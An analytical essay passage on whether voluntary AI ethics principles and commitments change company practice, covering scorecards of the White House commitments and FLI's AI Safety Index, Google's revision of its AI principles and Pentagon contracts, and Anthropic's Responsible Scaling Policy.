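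Their account also suggests that ethics staff get their influence from their companies' strategic concerns. Companies pursued ethical AI largely to keep the trust of customers, business partners and employees, and to pre-empt or prepare for regulation. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy used Facebook users' data without their consent, had shown how much damage a company could suffer, and ethics managers can use such cases to make an argument that sales directors will take seriously.

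Fear of bad publicity also limits that influence, because it gives managers little help with harms that nobody outside the company will notice. Suppose an ethics manager at the rescue-software company wants to delay a release because the software misses too many people at night. The families will never learn that the aircraft flew over their relatives, so a scandal is unlikely, and the sales director can point to a definite cost of delay. The manager would then need the authority to stop the release, or a rule that the company has already agreed to follow. The influence can also disappear when customers lose interest or legislators drop a bill.

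"Pre-empt" and "prepare for" also describe different aims. A company preparing for a law has reason to build the tests it expects the law to require, while a company trying to pre-empt one may need only principles. An ethics committee could serve either purpose, and its members might not know which one the company's lobbyists had in mind. The interviews support part of the critics' argument by showing that some companies had regulation in mind when they worked on ethics, but they don't show that this work delayed or weakened any law.

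Amazon's tool for sorting résumés shows that general principles may contribute little to a good decision. Amazon trained the tool to find applicants like those it had hired before, who were mostly men, and the tool learned to reject women. Amazon couldn't fix the problem and scrapped the project. That required someone to discover the bias and someone with enough authority to cancel the product. Hirsch and Turner don't attribute the discovery or the cancellation to a set of principles, and de Laat's later list still shows Amazon with none of its own.

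All 23 managers worked on ethics, so they may have overestimated how much their work mattered, and their accounts don't cover companies without such staff. The interviews, the startup survey and de Laat's review also predate the chatbot boom, which raised the commercial value of releasing a model quickly. De Laat left OpenAI off the list he compiled in early 2021 because it had only recently begun selling products. An ethics manager today might have a larger staff and better tools than the one who gave up after 34 pages, but would probably also have to justify a much more expensive delay.

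## Scoring companies against their own promises

De Laat's web search recorded what companies had chosen to disclose about principles that each had written for itself. In 2023 the White House made a more even comparison possible by persuading leading AI companies to sign the same eight commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to:

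- test their models by trying to make them misbehave, which is known as red-teaming, using both their own staff and outside experts
- share information about risks with other companies and with governments
- protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run a copy
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognize them
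- publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for
- do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- support the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change, and help people learn about the technology

The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering the same issues took effect. The list is more specific than Google's 2018 principles, but the White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies followed it.

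### Turning eight commitments into 30 questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split each commitment into two to seven yes-or-no indicators, using the commitment's own words. Protecting model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company stores the weights securely, has a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. Scoring 16 companies on all 30 indicators required 480 judgements.

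The researchers used only material the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as model documentation, research papers, policies and blog posts, and ignored leaks and press reports. They also used the AI search service Perplexity to find pages they had missed. For each indicator, a company earned a point if its documents showed that it had met the indicator, and zero if the documents fell short or the researchers found none.

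OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%. One of the five it missed was for reporting its model's limitations. The documentation for its o1 model discussed several safety problems, but the researchers didn't consider it a comprehensive account of what the model does badly. A more lenient scorer might have given OpenAI the point, raising its score to 86.7%.

Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. All four then discussed the other 117 and settled on a score for each. The agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the companies earned about half the available points, and two people who each said yes at random half the time would agree on about half the items. The scores are therefore precise enough to separate OpenAI from Apple, but not to reliably rank OpenAI above Anthropic, which was one point behind. The researchers published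 a reason for every score, so a company that thinks it deserved a point can identify the exact mistake.

### Early signatories and late ones

The average score was 53.3%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Apple came last with four points out of 30, or 13.3%, but it had only five months between signing and the cut-off date. Both earlier groups had more than 15 months, so Wang and colleagues doubt that the July group's two extra months explain its higher average. They suspect that the commitments suited that group's business better.

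Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, predicted scores even better. Its six members took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. But these six were also all the July signatories except Inflection, which scored 36.7%. The scores therefore can't separate the effect of signing early from that of belonging to the forum, or of being a leading developer with plenty of staff to write documentation. Membership also earned points directly, because the researchers counted it as a way of sharing information. This accounts for at most two points out of 30, or about seven percentage points of a gap of nearly 34.

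The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives their average as 17% in its abstract and introduction but 22.9% in its results, and the difference comes from Palantir. As far as the researchers knew, Palantir didn't develop frontier models, so they gave it all three points by default in their detailed scores. That brings the companies' total to 11 out of 48 points, or 22.9%. The introduction instead lists Palantir among the companies with zero, which makes the total 8 out of 48, or 16.7%. It would make more sense to leave Palantir out, since it had no frontier model weights to protect, and the average would then be 8 out of 45, or 17.8%.

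Ten of the remaining 15 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on protecting weights. They may still have protected their weights, and companies have a good reason not to tell thieves how their security works. But Anthropic had disclosed an insider-risk programme, and OpenAI and Microsoft had described how they control access, so the others could probably have disclosed something without helping thieves.

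### Points that came too easily

The companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92.2%. But eight of the 16 had no models that produced audio or images, so the researchers automatically gave each of them all four points. The other eight averaged about 84%, including Apple, which scored zero.

These 32 automatic points and Palantir's three for model weights make the companies look somewhat better than they were. Removing them from both the points earned and the points available lowers the companies' combined score from 53.3% to 49.7%. The effect on a single company can be much larger. Half of Palantir's 14 points were automatic, and without them its score falls from 47% to 30%.

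Vague wording also made some points easy to earn. The companies had committed to "protecting children" without saying from what or how. Meta earned this point for working with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organizations that fight child abuse, even though end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. When the wording was this loose, Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company was also doing something that worked against it. They question whether commitments this general mean anything.

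All 16 companies also earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. The researchers weren't sure that its members told one another about risks. All 16 earned another point for reporting what their models can do, which they would want to tell customers anyway.

Some companies lost points because their documents were vague. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but earned nothing for them, because the researchers couldn't tell whether the exercises covered the risks named in the commitments. Other scoring decisions are harder to follow. Amazon earned no point for helping businesses use AI to develop drugs and save energy, because the researchers considered this ordinary commerce. Palantir earned that point for a partnership in which an energy company used its software, and the published reasons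 don't explain why this was less commercial.

The totals also depend on how much each item counts. A programme for catching insiders who might steal a model earned one point, the same as a list of prohibited uses. If each of the eight commitments counts equally instead, the average falls from 53% to 49%, and Microsoft moves ahead of Google.

A simpler check produced broadly similar results. According to Wang and colleagues, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories after one year what they had done, and six replied. The magazine found that they had taken steps on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but had made less progress on sharing information, rewarding outside reports and reporting publicly. The two checks used different evidence, so their agreement makes the general pattern more believable, though both relied on what companies said about themselves.

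### The Future of Life Institute's grades

A company can fully keep a weak promise, so it's also useful to compare companies with an outside standard. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, does this about twice a year. For the summer edition of FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they supplemented the companies' own publications with press reports, test results and a survey of the companies.

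| Company | Score (4.0 is an A) | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | No |

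No company earned an overall grade above C+, although some did better in particular areas, and Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information. Grades were lowest, at D+ or below, for existential safety, which covers how a company plans to keep control of AI that could threaten humanity.

These grades depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement. Each reviewer read the evidence, decided how much weight to give each indicator and chose a letter for each area. FLI then averaged the letters and kept the individual grades confidential. Outsiders can read the evidence but can't tell which facts lowered a company's grade, whereas Wang and colleagues published their reasons.

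Small differences in judgement can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If the overall score is a plain average, one reviewer could have restored the C+ by grading OpenAI one step higher in every area, such as C+ instead of C. That would have raised the score by at least 0.3 divided by seven, or about 0.04. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large for one reviewer to have caused.

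FLI also isn't a neutral examiner. It says it wants the grades to put reputational pressure on companies, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that several reviewers share FLI's serious concerns about advanced AI. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded a group that campaigns for AI regulation. A panel less worried about human extinction might have given higher grades for existential safety, but it would probably still have agreed on which companies had not published a safety framework.

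Two of the ten indicators for sharing information are especially awkward because they give companies credit for answering FLI's own survey and for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that FLI lists among its projects. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the statement called for a ban on superintelligence until it is controllable and has public support. A company could have excellent tests and still oppose such a ban, so whether it endorsed the statement reflects its politics more than its safeguards. Because the reviewers chose their own weights, nobody outside the panel can tell how much these two indicators affected the scores.

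Three more indicators concern voluntary commitments to governments or international bodies, such as the promises companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The index therefore partly measures promises. The risk assessment area comes closer to measuring safeguards, because FLI told its reviewers to look at tests that companies had carried out.

### Who answered the survey

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering may have helped them, since the survey asked about matters that companies often don't publish, such as how they protect whistleblowers and how they test models that only their own staff use. Companies with more to show may also have been more willing to answer. But answering didn't guarantee a good grade, since Z.ai answered and scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud, which didn't.

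Changes in Meta's and xAI's rankings fit the first explanation. In the summer 2025 edition, Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded answers from OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, but none from Meta. By summer 2026, Meta was answering and xAI had stopped. Between the last two editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. But Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework, and the reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, so survey participation can't fully explain the changes in rank.

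FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told Axios that more than half of the companies now take part, when at first there was hardly any interest, and that this "shows that they care". Three of seven companies answered in summer 2025. The following winter, five of eight did, according to Fortune (2025). In the latest edition, in summer 2026, the number stayed at five but out of nine companies, so the share fell slightly.

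Mistral came last and told Axios that the index penalizes companies that publish their model weights, since the businesses that download the models can add the safety controls they need. AFP noted in a report carried by NDTV that the three Chinese companies in the index also publish open models and finished in the bottom half.

Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One measures how well a company stops people from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is much harder to prevent once anyone can download the weights. But a company that publishes its weights can still publish a safety framework, as the reviewers recommended Mistral do, and tell staff how to report a danger.

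### Better frameworks with weaker promises

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each pledged to stop developing or releasing a model if the required safeguards weren't ready. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports that all four had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. This is the most important finding for the dispute over principles, and one reviewer described the change as a "moving goalpost". FLI has a stake in the subject, but the companies publish their frameworks, so anyone can compare the old wording with the new.

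The grades hardly reflect this change. Anthropic got a C+ for its safety framework in the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). In the next edition, FLI told Anthropic to reverse its retreat on pausing, but Anthropic's grade for the same area rose to B-. The advice and the grade can be consistent, because the grade covers how well a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks. The reviewers also found Anthropic's framework comparatively detailed and credited it with commitments to outside audits. A company's grade can therefore rise if it improves most of its framework, even if it weakens the commitment that would be most expensive to keep.

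Both sides of the dispute can find support in the same edition. FLI found that five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks, which fits the view that principles are a first step. But four of those five had retreated from their pause pledges, which fits the view that principles are a substitute for safeguards. Some of the fuller frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union were also approaching, so the added detail may owe more to the law than to anything the companies learned from their earlier principles.

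The reviewers also judged that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, leaders' reassuring public statements didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. They concluded that stated commitments were an unreliable guide to practice. This supports the critics, but the reviewers based their judgment partly on how the companies lobbied. A company could oppose a bill because it thought the bill was badly written, and reviewers who favour regulation may be slow to accept that explanation.

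Grades are hard to compare across editions because the test keeps changing. FLI graded six companies in 2024, seven in summer 2025, eight that winter and nine in summer 2026. The summer 2026 edition kept 35 indicators from the winter edition and added two, on how companies respond to serious incidents and on military use. Both count towards the grade for current harms, so a company's grade in that category could fall without any change in its conduct. Comparing single indicators over time would be safer than comparing overall grades.

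Other researchers have scored companies in different ways. As Wang and colleagues explain, the Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 indicators to measure how much developers disclose, from the data and computing power behind a model to its effects on society. Others have compared companies with the draft of the EU's AI law, a US government framework for managing AI risks, and recommendations from the British government. Almost all of these studies found large differences between companies, and in all of them researchers had trouble seeing what companies do internally. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that more organizations are adopting policies on responsible AI, but that progress is uneven and lags behind the spread of AI itself.

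### What a score can't show

A score based on public documents gives no credit for safety work that a company doesn't publish. Suppose the rescue-software company tests every version, delays any release that misses more than 20 of the 1,000 people, and tells nobody. A rival runs the same test, finds that its software misses 60 people, publishes the result and releases the software anyway. On an indicator such as "report safety evaluations", the rival earns the point and the careful company gets zero.

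That is partly fair, because the careful company could start cutting corners without anybody noticing. But its zero shows only that it didn't disclose its testing. The companies hadn't promised the White House that they would publish evidence, except in the sixth commitment, on public reporting, so most zeros don't show a broken promise.

High scores can mislead too, because writing a document is usually cheaper than changing a product. If investors and journalists cared about these scores, companies could hire people to fill the gaps in their documentation. A few might discover while writing that they had no insider-risk programme, and start one. Others would use the indicators' wording to describe what they already did. Both groups would gain the same points, and a researcher reading only the documents might not be able to tell them apart.

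An outside auditor with enough access could check whether a safeguard works without the company having to publish details of its security. The public score could then record that the auditor had checked the safeguard and whether it worked.

Scoring may still change companies by embarrassing them. Tegmark told Axios that FLI's survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, but he runs the organization that produces it and gave no example. Somewhat better evidence comes from an older index, which Ranking Digital Rights has used since 2015 to score telecommunications and technology companies on users' rights. Wang and colleagues cite a study of the 2018 edition, which found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use. The study drew on internal documents and interviews with representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. That finding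 shows that the scores helped people put pressure on companies, but not that the companies gave in.

None of these scores shows what the companies would have done without their promises. Wang and colleagues searched for what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first group signed. A company that started paying outsiders to report weaknesses in February 2023 could earn the same point as one that started because of the commitments. Companies also did well on items that were good for business anyway, such as describing what their models can do.

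A better design would score the same companies before and after signing, alongside similar companies that never signed. Suppose the signatories' average rose from 35% to 53%. If the others rose from 25% to 43%, the commitments would seem to have added nothing, because both groups gained 18 points. If the others rose only to 30%, the commitments could explain the remaining 13 points. King and Lenox had mandatory reports from before Responsible Care began, but AI researchers would have to reconstruct the earlier scores from old web pages, many of which companies have since taken down or replaced. They would also have trouble finding non-signatories comparable to OpenAI and Google.

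Wang and colleagues propose that, about six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report listing what they did to meet it. They hope such reports would also show whether the commitment changed what companies did. Readers could easily compare a list of actions with the promise, but a company could credit the commitment with something it had already planned, as could the startups that Bessen and colleagues surveyed. The report would be more convincing if the company had also published its plans on the day it signed, so that readers could see what it added afterwards.

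## How Google revised its AI principles

Unlike the White House scores, which compare sixteen companies over a short period, Google's record covers one company over more than eight years. That is long enough to see what Google built on its 2018 principles and which of them it gave up.

### The review process

When Google published the principles in June 2018, it set up a central team of about six full-time staff to apply them, according to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). By December, Google had three levels of review, as it explained in a post marking the first six months. A team that included ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers made the initial assessments. Senior experts from across the company could advise, and a council of senior executives decided the hardest cases. Any team could ask for advice, and reviewers used earlier decisions as precedents, according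 to Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*.

By then Google had carried out more than 100 reviews, and most projects had passed. It changed some projects, such as research on lip-reading software. It also decided not to offer general-purpose facial recognition to other companies until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions". That was a year and a half before IBM, Microsoft and Amazon stepped back from selling facial recognition to the police. IBM and Microsoft also had principles in 2018, so principles alone can't explain why Google held back earlier. An internal body with the power to stop a product might explain it.

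Another case involved a research paper on a faster way to make software imitate a particular voice. The method could help people who had lost their voices, but also fraudsters. According to Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), reviewers thought the paper carried little risk and let the researchers publish it, but Google would not release the code or the models.

Credit scoring is the best example of Google learning from its principles. In 2019 a committee in its cloud business considered a product for judging people's creditworthiness. It concluded that, with the data and methods available, the product could disadvantage people by gender or race. A second committee, whose four senior executives all had to agree, later turned down many proposals for custom credit projects. Google then paused such projects until it could reduce the risks. Within about two years, Google had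 turned the principle "avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias" into a definite rule about one kind of product, the kind of learning that Whittlestone and colleagues had recommended.

These accounts all come from Google, which had a strong incentive to choose flattering cases. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports more than 500 reviews that year, over twice as many as before, mostly of products using generative AI. That count reveals little without the number of reviews that ended in refusal. Google was also merging the reviews into its general system for managing business risks, which may have brought ethical questions to more products or reduced ethics to a routine check before launch.

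A Google spokesperson confirmed that Project Dragonfly, a censored search service for China, had not gone through the new review process, according to a Business Insider report carried by Pulse Live. Dragonfly was older than the process, but it would have been an excellent test of Google's new principles.

### An outside council and two departures

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an external advisory council to consider questions such as facial recognition and fairness. Its eight members included Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher who also sat on the EU's expert group, according to VentureBeat's *Google gathers an external panel to consider AI challenges* (2019). Google dissolved the council within days, after employees protested against one of its members.

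The council could only have advised, so it would have fallen short of the independent review that EFF had asked for. Google could have appointed different members, but two years later de Laat found that it had no outside advisory group. It did bring in outsiders for particular products. The consultancy BSR assessed the human rights risks of a tool that recognizes celebrities, which Google released as a much narrower alternative to general facial recognition. BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) states that Google paid for the work and built BSR's recommendations into the product. BSR kept editorial control but did not review the tool's performance data.

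Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's ethical AI research team. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, which power today's chatbots. Google said she had resigned, while she said it had fired her. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021.

In its 2021 progress report, Google referred only to "a prominent researcher" who had left. It said it had since made its review of research papers more consistent and transparent, and had appointed specialists to review sensitive departures. That same year, its executive council allowed research on large language models to continue "cautiously" but ruled that Google should not launch one without a full review under the principles.

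Google's reviewers therefore took up the subject of Gebru's paper, but only after the company had lost one of the people who knew most about it. Her departure weakens the argument that principles give staff something to cite. The 2018 text promised "open inquiry", but that promise is of little use to employees who think citing it could end their careers.

### Military contracts under the old list

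The 2018 exclusions left Google free to do a good deal of military work, and by November 2021 Wired was reporting that the company was getting closer to the Pentagon again. Google and Amazon also shared a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to supply Israel with cloud computing and AI. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, Google maintained that the project was not intended for sensitive weapons or intelligence work. But Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the contract provides AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers.

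Whether Nimbus broke the 2018 principles depends on how strictly one reads "principal purpose", because general cloud software has many purposes even when an arms manufacturer rents it. A company could comply with the wording of the exclusion while supplying much of what a modern army needs.

### What changed on 4 February 2025

Google replaced its seven aims with three "core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It also removed the list of applications it would not pursue.

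| Subject | June 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Excluded, along with other technologies mainly meant to injure people | No exclusion |
| Surveillance | Excluded if it violates internationally accepted norms | No exclusion |
| International law and human rights | Technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles excluded | Oversight, due diligence and feedback to "align with" those principles |
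| Risk of harm | Technologies likely to cause overall harm excluded; material risks acceptable only if benefits substantially outweigh them | Case-by-case judgement of whether benefits substantially outweigh risks |
| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |

Google kept most of the vague wording in some form, including "appropriate". It also kept the weighing of benefits against risks, which became more important. In 2018 this weighing was a way to decide individual cases within limits, but after the revision it was most of what remained.

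The change matters most for projects that the old exclusion plainly covered. If an army had asked Google in 2024 to build software for aiming a gun at people, an employee could have objected by pointing to the weapons exclusion. A year later, the employee would have had to argue that the benefits didn't substantially outweigh the risks, and executives who wanted the contract could have disagreed.

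### How Google explained it

Google announced the new tenets in the second half of a post about its annual progress report. The post, Google's *Responsible AI*, also introduced an update to Google DeepMind's safety framework but does not mention that Google had removed the list. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) identified the missing passage from screenshots of the earlier page in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. When AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred the agency to a blog post that didn't mention the old promises, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

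In the post, Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave several reasons for updating the principles. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people used. Governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks that companies could follow. There was also global competition for leadership in AI, and Hassabis and Manyika believed that democracies should lead and that companies sharing their values should help to "support national security".

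Only the last reason has much to do with weapons. The spread of AI to billions of people doesn't explain why Google should be willing to build a weapon it would have refused to build in 2018, though it might justify new rules on privacy or testing. Hassabis and Manyika also wrote that experience, research and threat intelligence had deepened their understanding of AI, but they gave no example of the old limits preventing something worthwhile. A year later Google (2026) still described the change only as reflecting "our latest understanding of the opportunities and risks".

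Google was at least candid in citing competition as a reason. That reason suggests its priorities had changed with circumstances, rather than that it had learned a rule was badly written. Google also gave no notice of the change.

### The objections

Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* argued that the reversal showed why voluntary guidelines can't replace enforceable law. The group wasn't sure how far Google had followed the old principles, but noted that workers had at least been able to cite them when opposing a project. It slightly overstated what Google had given up. It described the old principles as a ban on AI whose primary purpose is surveillance, but they had excluded only surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

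Three US senators, Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch, wrote to Pichai on 19 February. According to the letter from Senator Markey's office, they asked whether Google was already developing weapons and how it would carry out the oversight and testing it had newly promised. They also asked it to commit to consulting workers, experts and affected communities before developing anything that conflicted with the 2018 principles. Those principles would then still have been used to decide which projects needed extra scrutiny, a sensible compromise if Google thought outright refusal was too rigid.

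Margaret Mitchell told Bloomberg that Google had erased the work of many people inside and outside the company and would now probably deploy technology "that can kill people". *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, noted that the change came shortly after President Trump overturned his predecessor's order on AI safety.

### Whether the ban was a poor rule

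Google's post didn't argue directly against the weapons ban, but a reasonable case against it is that it judged a product by its purpose and ignored its effects. For example, a strict reader of the 2018 text would have excluded software that helps a pilot tell an ambulance from an army truck before firing, because it directly facilitates an attack, even if it saved lives. A reviewer free to weigh benefits against risks could approve the software.

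The ban was also poorly suited to general-purpose models. A model that summarizes documents can summarize a hospital's records or a list of bombing targets, and a promise not to build weapons gives little guidance on selling such a model. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist, raised the underlying problem when the principles first appeared, asking in Santa Clara University's *Google CEO* (2018) what responsibility developers of dual-use technology still have after releasing it.

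The revision can also be defended on democratic grounds, since voters can remove a government whose defence policy they dislike but can't remove Google's executives. At a staff meeting in January 2026, Hassabis said that "it's incumbent on us to work with democratically elected governments", according to Claw Times, a small website relaying a press report based on a recording. Defenders can add that if careful companies refuse military work, armies will buy from careless ones.

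These arguments gave Google good reason to improve its list but less reason to drop it. Google could have allowed software that reduces civilian deaths and still refused to build weapons that choose their own targets. The old exclusion didn't cover general-purpose models, because injury isn't their principal purpose, so their spread was a reason to add rules about how they are used. The argument from democracy doesn't explain why Google also gave up its limit on surveillance, since elected governments can violate international norms too.

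### Gemini on classified networks

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gave all defence personnel access to Google's Gemini chatbot. In March 2026 Google provided Gemini agents, which can carry out tasks with some independence, to the Pentagon's workforce of three million for unclassified work, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026).

On 27 April more than 600 employees asked Pichai to reject classified work, because Google's staff would be unable to find out how the military used the technology. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed the request openly. Google signed a classified contract the same day. It allowed the Pentagon to use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", as The Information first reported. On 1 May the Pentagon listed Google as one of eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according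 to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

The contract wording quoted in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* states that the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight". Some reports described this as a ban, but the wording is weaker than that, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said that such phrasing carries no legal weight. The quoted wording also states that Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions. Google agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request, whereas OpenAI said it had kept full control of its safety systems in a similar deal.

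Google might have been able to sign this contract under the 2018 principles, since Gemini's principal purpose isn't to injure anyone. But the deal would have been harder to defend, because Google had promised in those principles to "work to limit" harmful applications and, in appropriate cases, to monitor systems after deployment. It can do little of either on a network it can't see. Public reporting hasn't established that Google's models select targets.

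Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, had drafted a counterproposal with firmer limits and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to policy staff. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner recounts that senior managers had insisted Google wouldn't sign, and that nobody acted on his proposal before Google signed. He resigned in June. Turner also points out that Hassabis and DeepMind had pledged in 2018 not to take part in developing or using lethal autonomous weapons.

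Hassabis has claimed that "nothing's changed about our principles", even though he co-wrote the post that accompanied their revision. On the most charitable reading, he regards weighing benefits against risks as the principle, and the list of banned uses as one application of it. Google used that test in both 2018 and 2025, but in 2018 it had told the public that it would refuse weapons work rather than judge each weapon on its merits.

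A Google director also resigned over the Pentagon contracts, Collins (2026) reports in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. The researcher Andreas Kirsch and the engineer Sofia Liguori followed in October, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Hassabis stepped aside as DeepMind's chief executive in August. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) noted that this came after considerable pushback from employees, and that some company sources partly blamed low morale for the delay of a major model. Employees told Fortune about a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts", but they also complained about delays and departures (*The end of an era at Google DeepMind*, 2026). The contracts probably hurt Google, but it is hard to say how much.

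### How the case fits each view

The first-step view explains the review process well. Google gave reviewers real authority, and by its own account they used it to stop products that it could have sold. Their decisions on facial recognition and credit scoring made vague principles more exact. The public text, however, became less exact. Google had promised in 2018 to adapt, and it did so by deleting its most exact limits and replacing them with commitments whose breach would be very hard to notice.

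Lost revenue is only part of the explanation. Reuters put the value of classified deals with major AI companies at up to $200 million each, less than the $250 million a year that Google had once expected from Maven. Political pressure may have mattered more, since Google revised the principles two weeks after a new administration took office. The Pentagon later excluded Anthropic from a deal for demanding guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but that dispute came a year after Google dropped its list, so fear of the same treatment can't explain Google's decision.

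The principles also gave staff less power than the argument for them predicts. Employees stopped Maven before Google had published any principles, but failed to stop the classified contract nearly eight years after it published them. The comparison is rough, since more than 4,000 people signed the first petition and just over 600 signed the second, and Google's rivals were also signing military contracts by 2026. Removing the list may also have weakened the second protest. When the BBC asked about the resignations, Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts for compliance with its AI principles. Under the 2018 principles, that reply would have meant that Google wasn't building weapons.

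The record doesn't prove that Google's principles substituted for safety practice, since no document shows Google citing them to cancel a safeguard. If the principles displaced anything, the most plausible candidate is the firmer policy that employees had asked for in 2018. Google offered a narrower promise that it could revise, and the protest subsided. If it had offered nothing, the employees might have won a firmer policy, or they might have gone back to work once Maven ended.

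## How AI laboratories revised their safety frameworks and pause pledges

Google's 2018 principles let the company decide when a safety test was appropriate. Safety frameworks were meant to leave less to companies' judgement by linking specific dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and, in several early versions, to a pause pledge. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI.

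### How a framework works

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defined AI Safety Levels modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which require laboratories to take stricter precautions with more dangerous organisms (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic placed its models at level 2 because any help they gave with biological weapons was too unreliable to be useful. A model would need level 3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

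By March 2025 the procedure in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* went roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic fully tests a model once its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, is four times that of the last model it fully tested. It also does so once six months of other improvements have built up.
2. The testers use versions without safety training, because a user might trick the model or a thief might strip out its protections.
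3. If Anthropic can't show that the model is well below a danger threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it.
4. It must then show that its safeguards work, for example by having experts try to extract dangerous help from the model.
5. If it can't, it restricts the model's release and the training of more capable ones.

Treating a model as dangerous when its risks are uncertain puts the burden of proof on the company, and Google's 2018 principles had no comparable rule. The weakness is that the company's own leaders judge the proof. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision and told the board before going ahead. Other companies have the same problem. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to prevent its leaders from overruling its safety advisory group, and found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without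 the executives' agreement.

### What the framework produced

The best evidence for frameworks is that Anthropic built the level 3 safeguards and switched them on in May 2025. It wasn't certain that its models had crossed the threshold, but its written framework required it to act as though they had. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop better classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for content about weapons.

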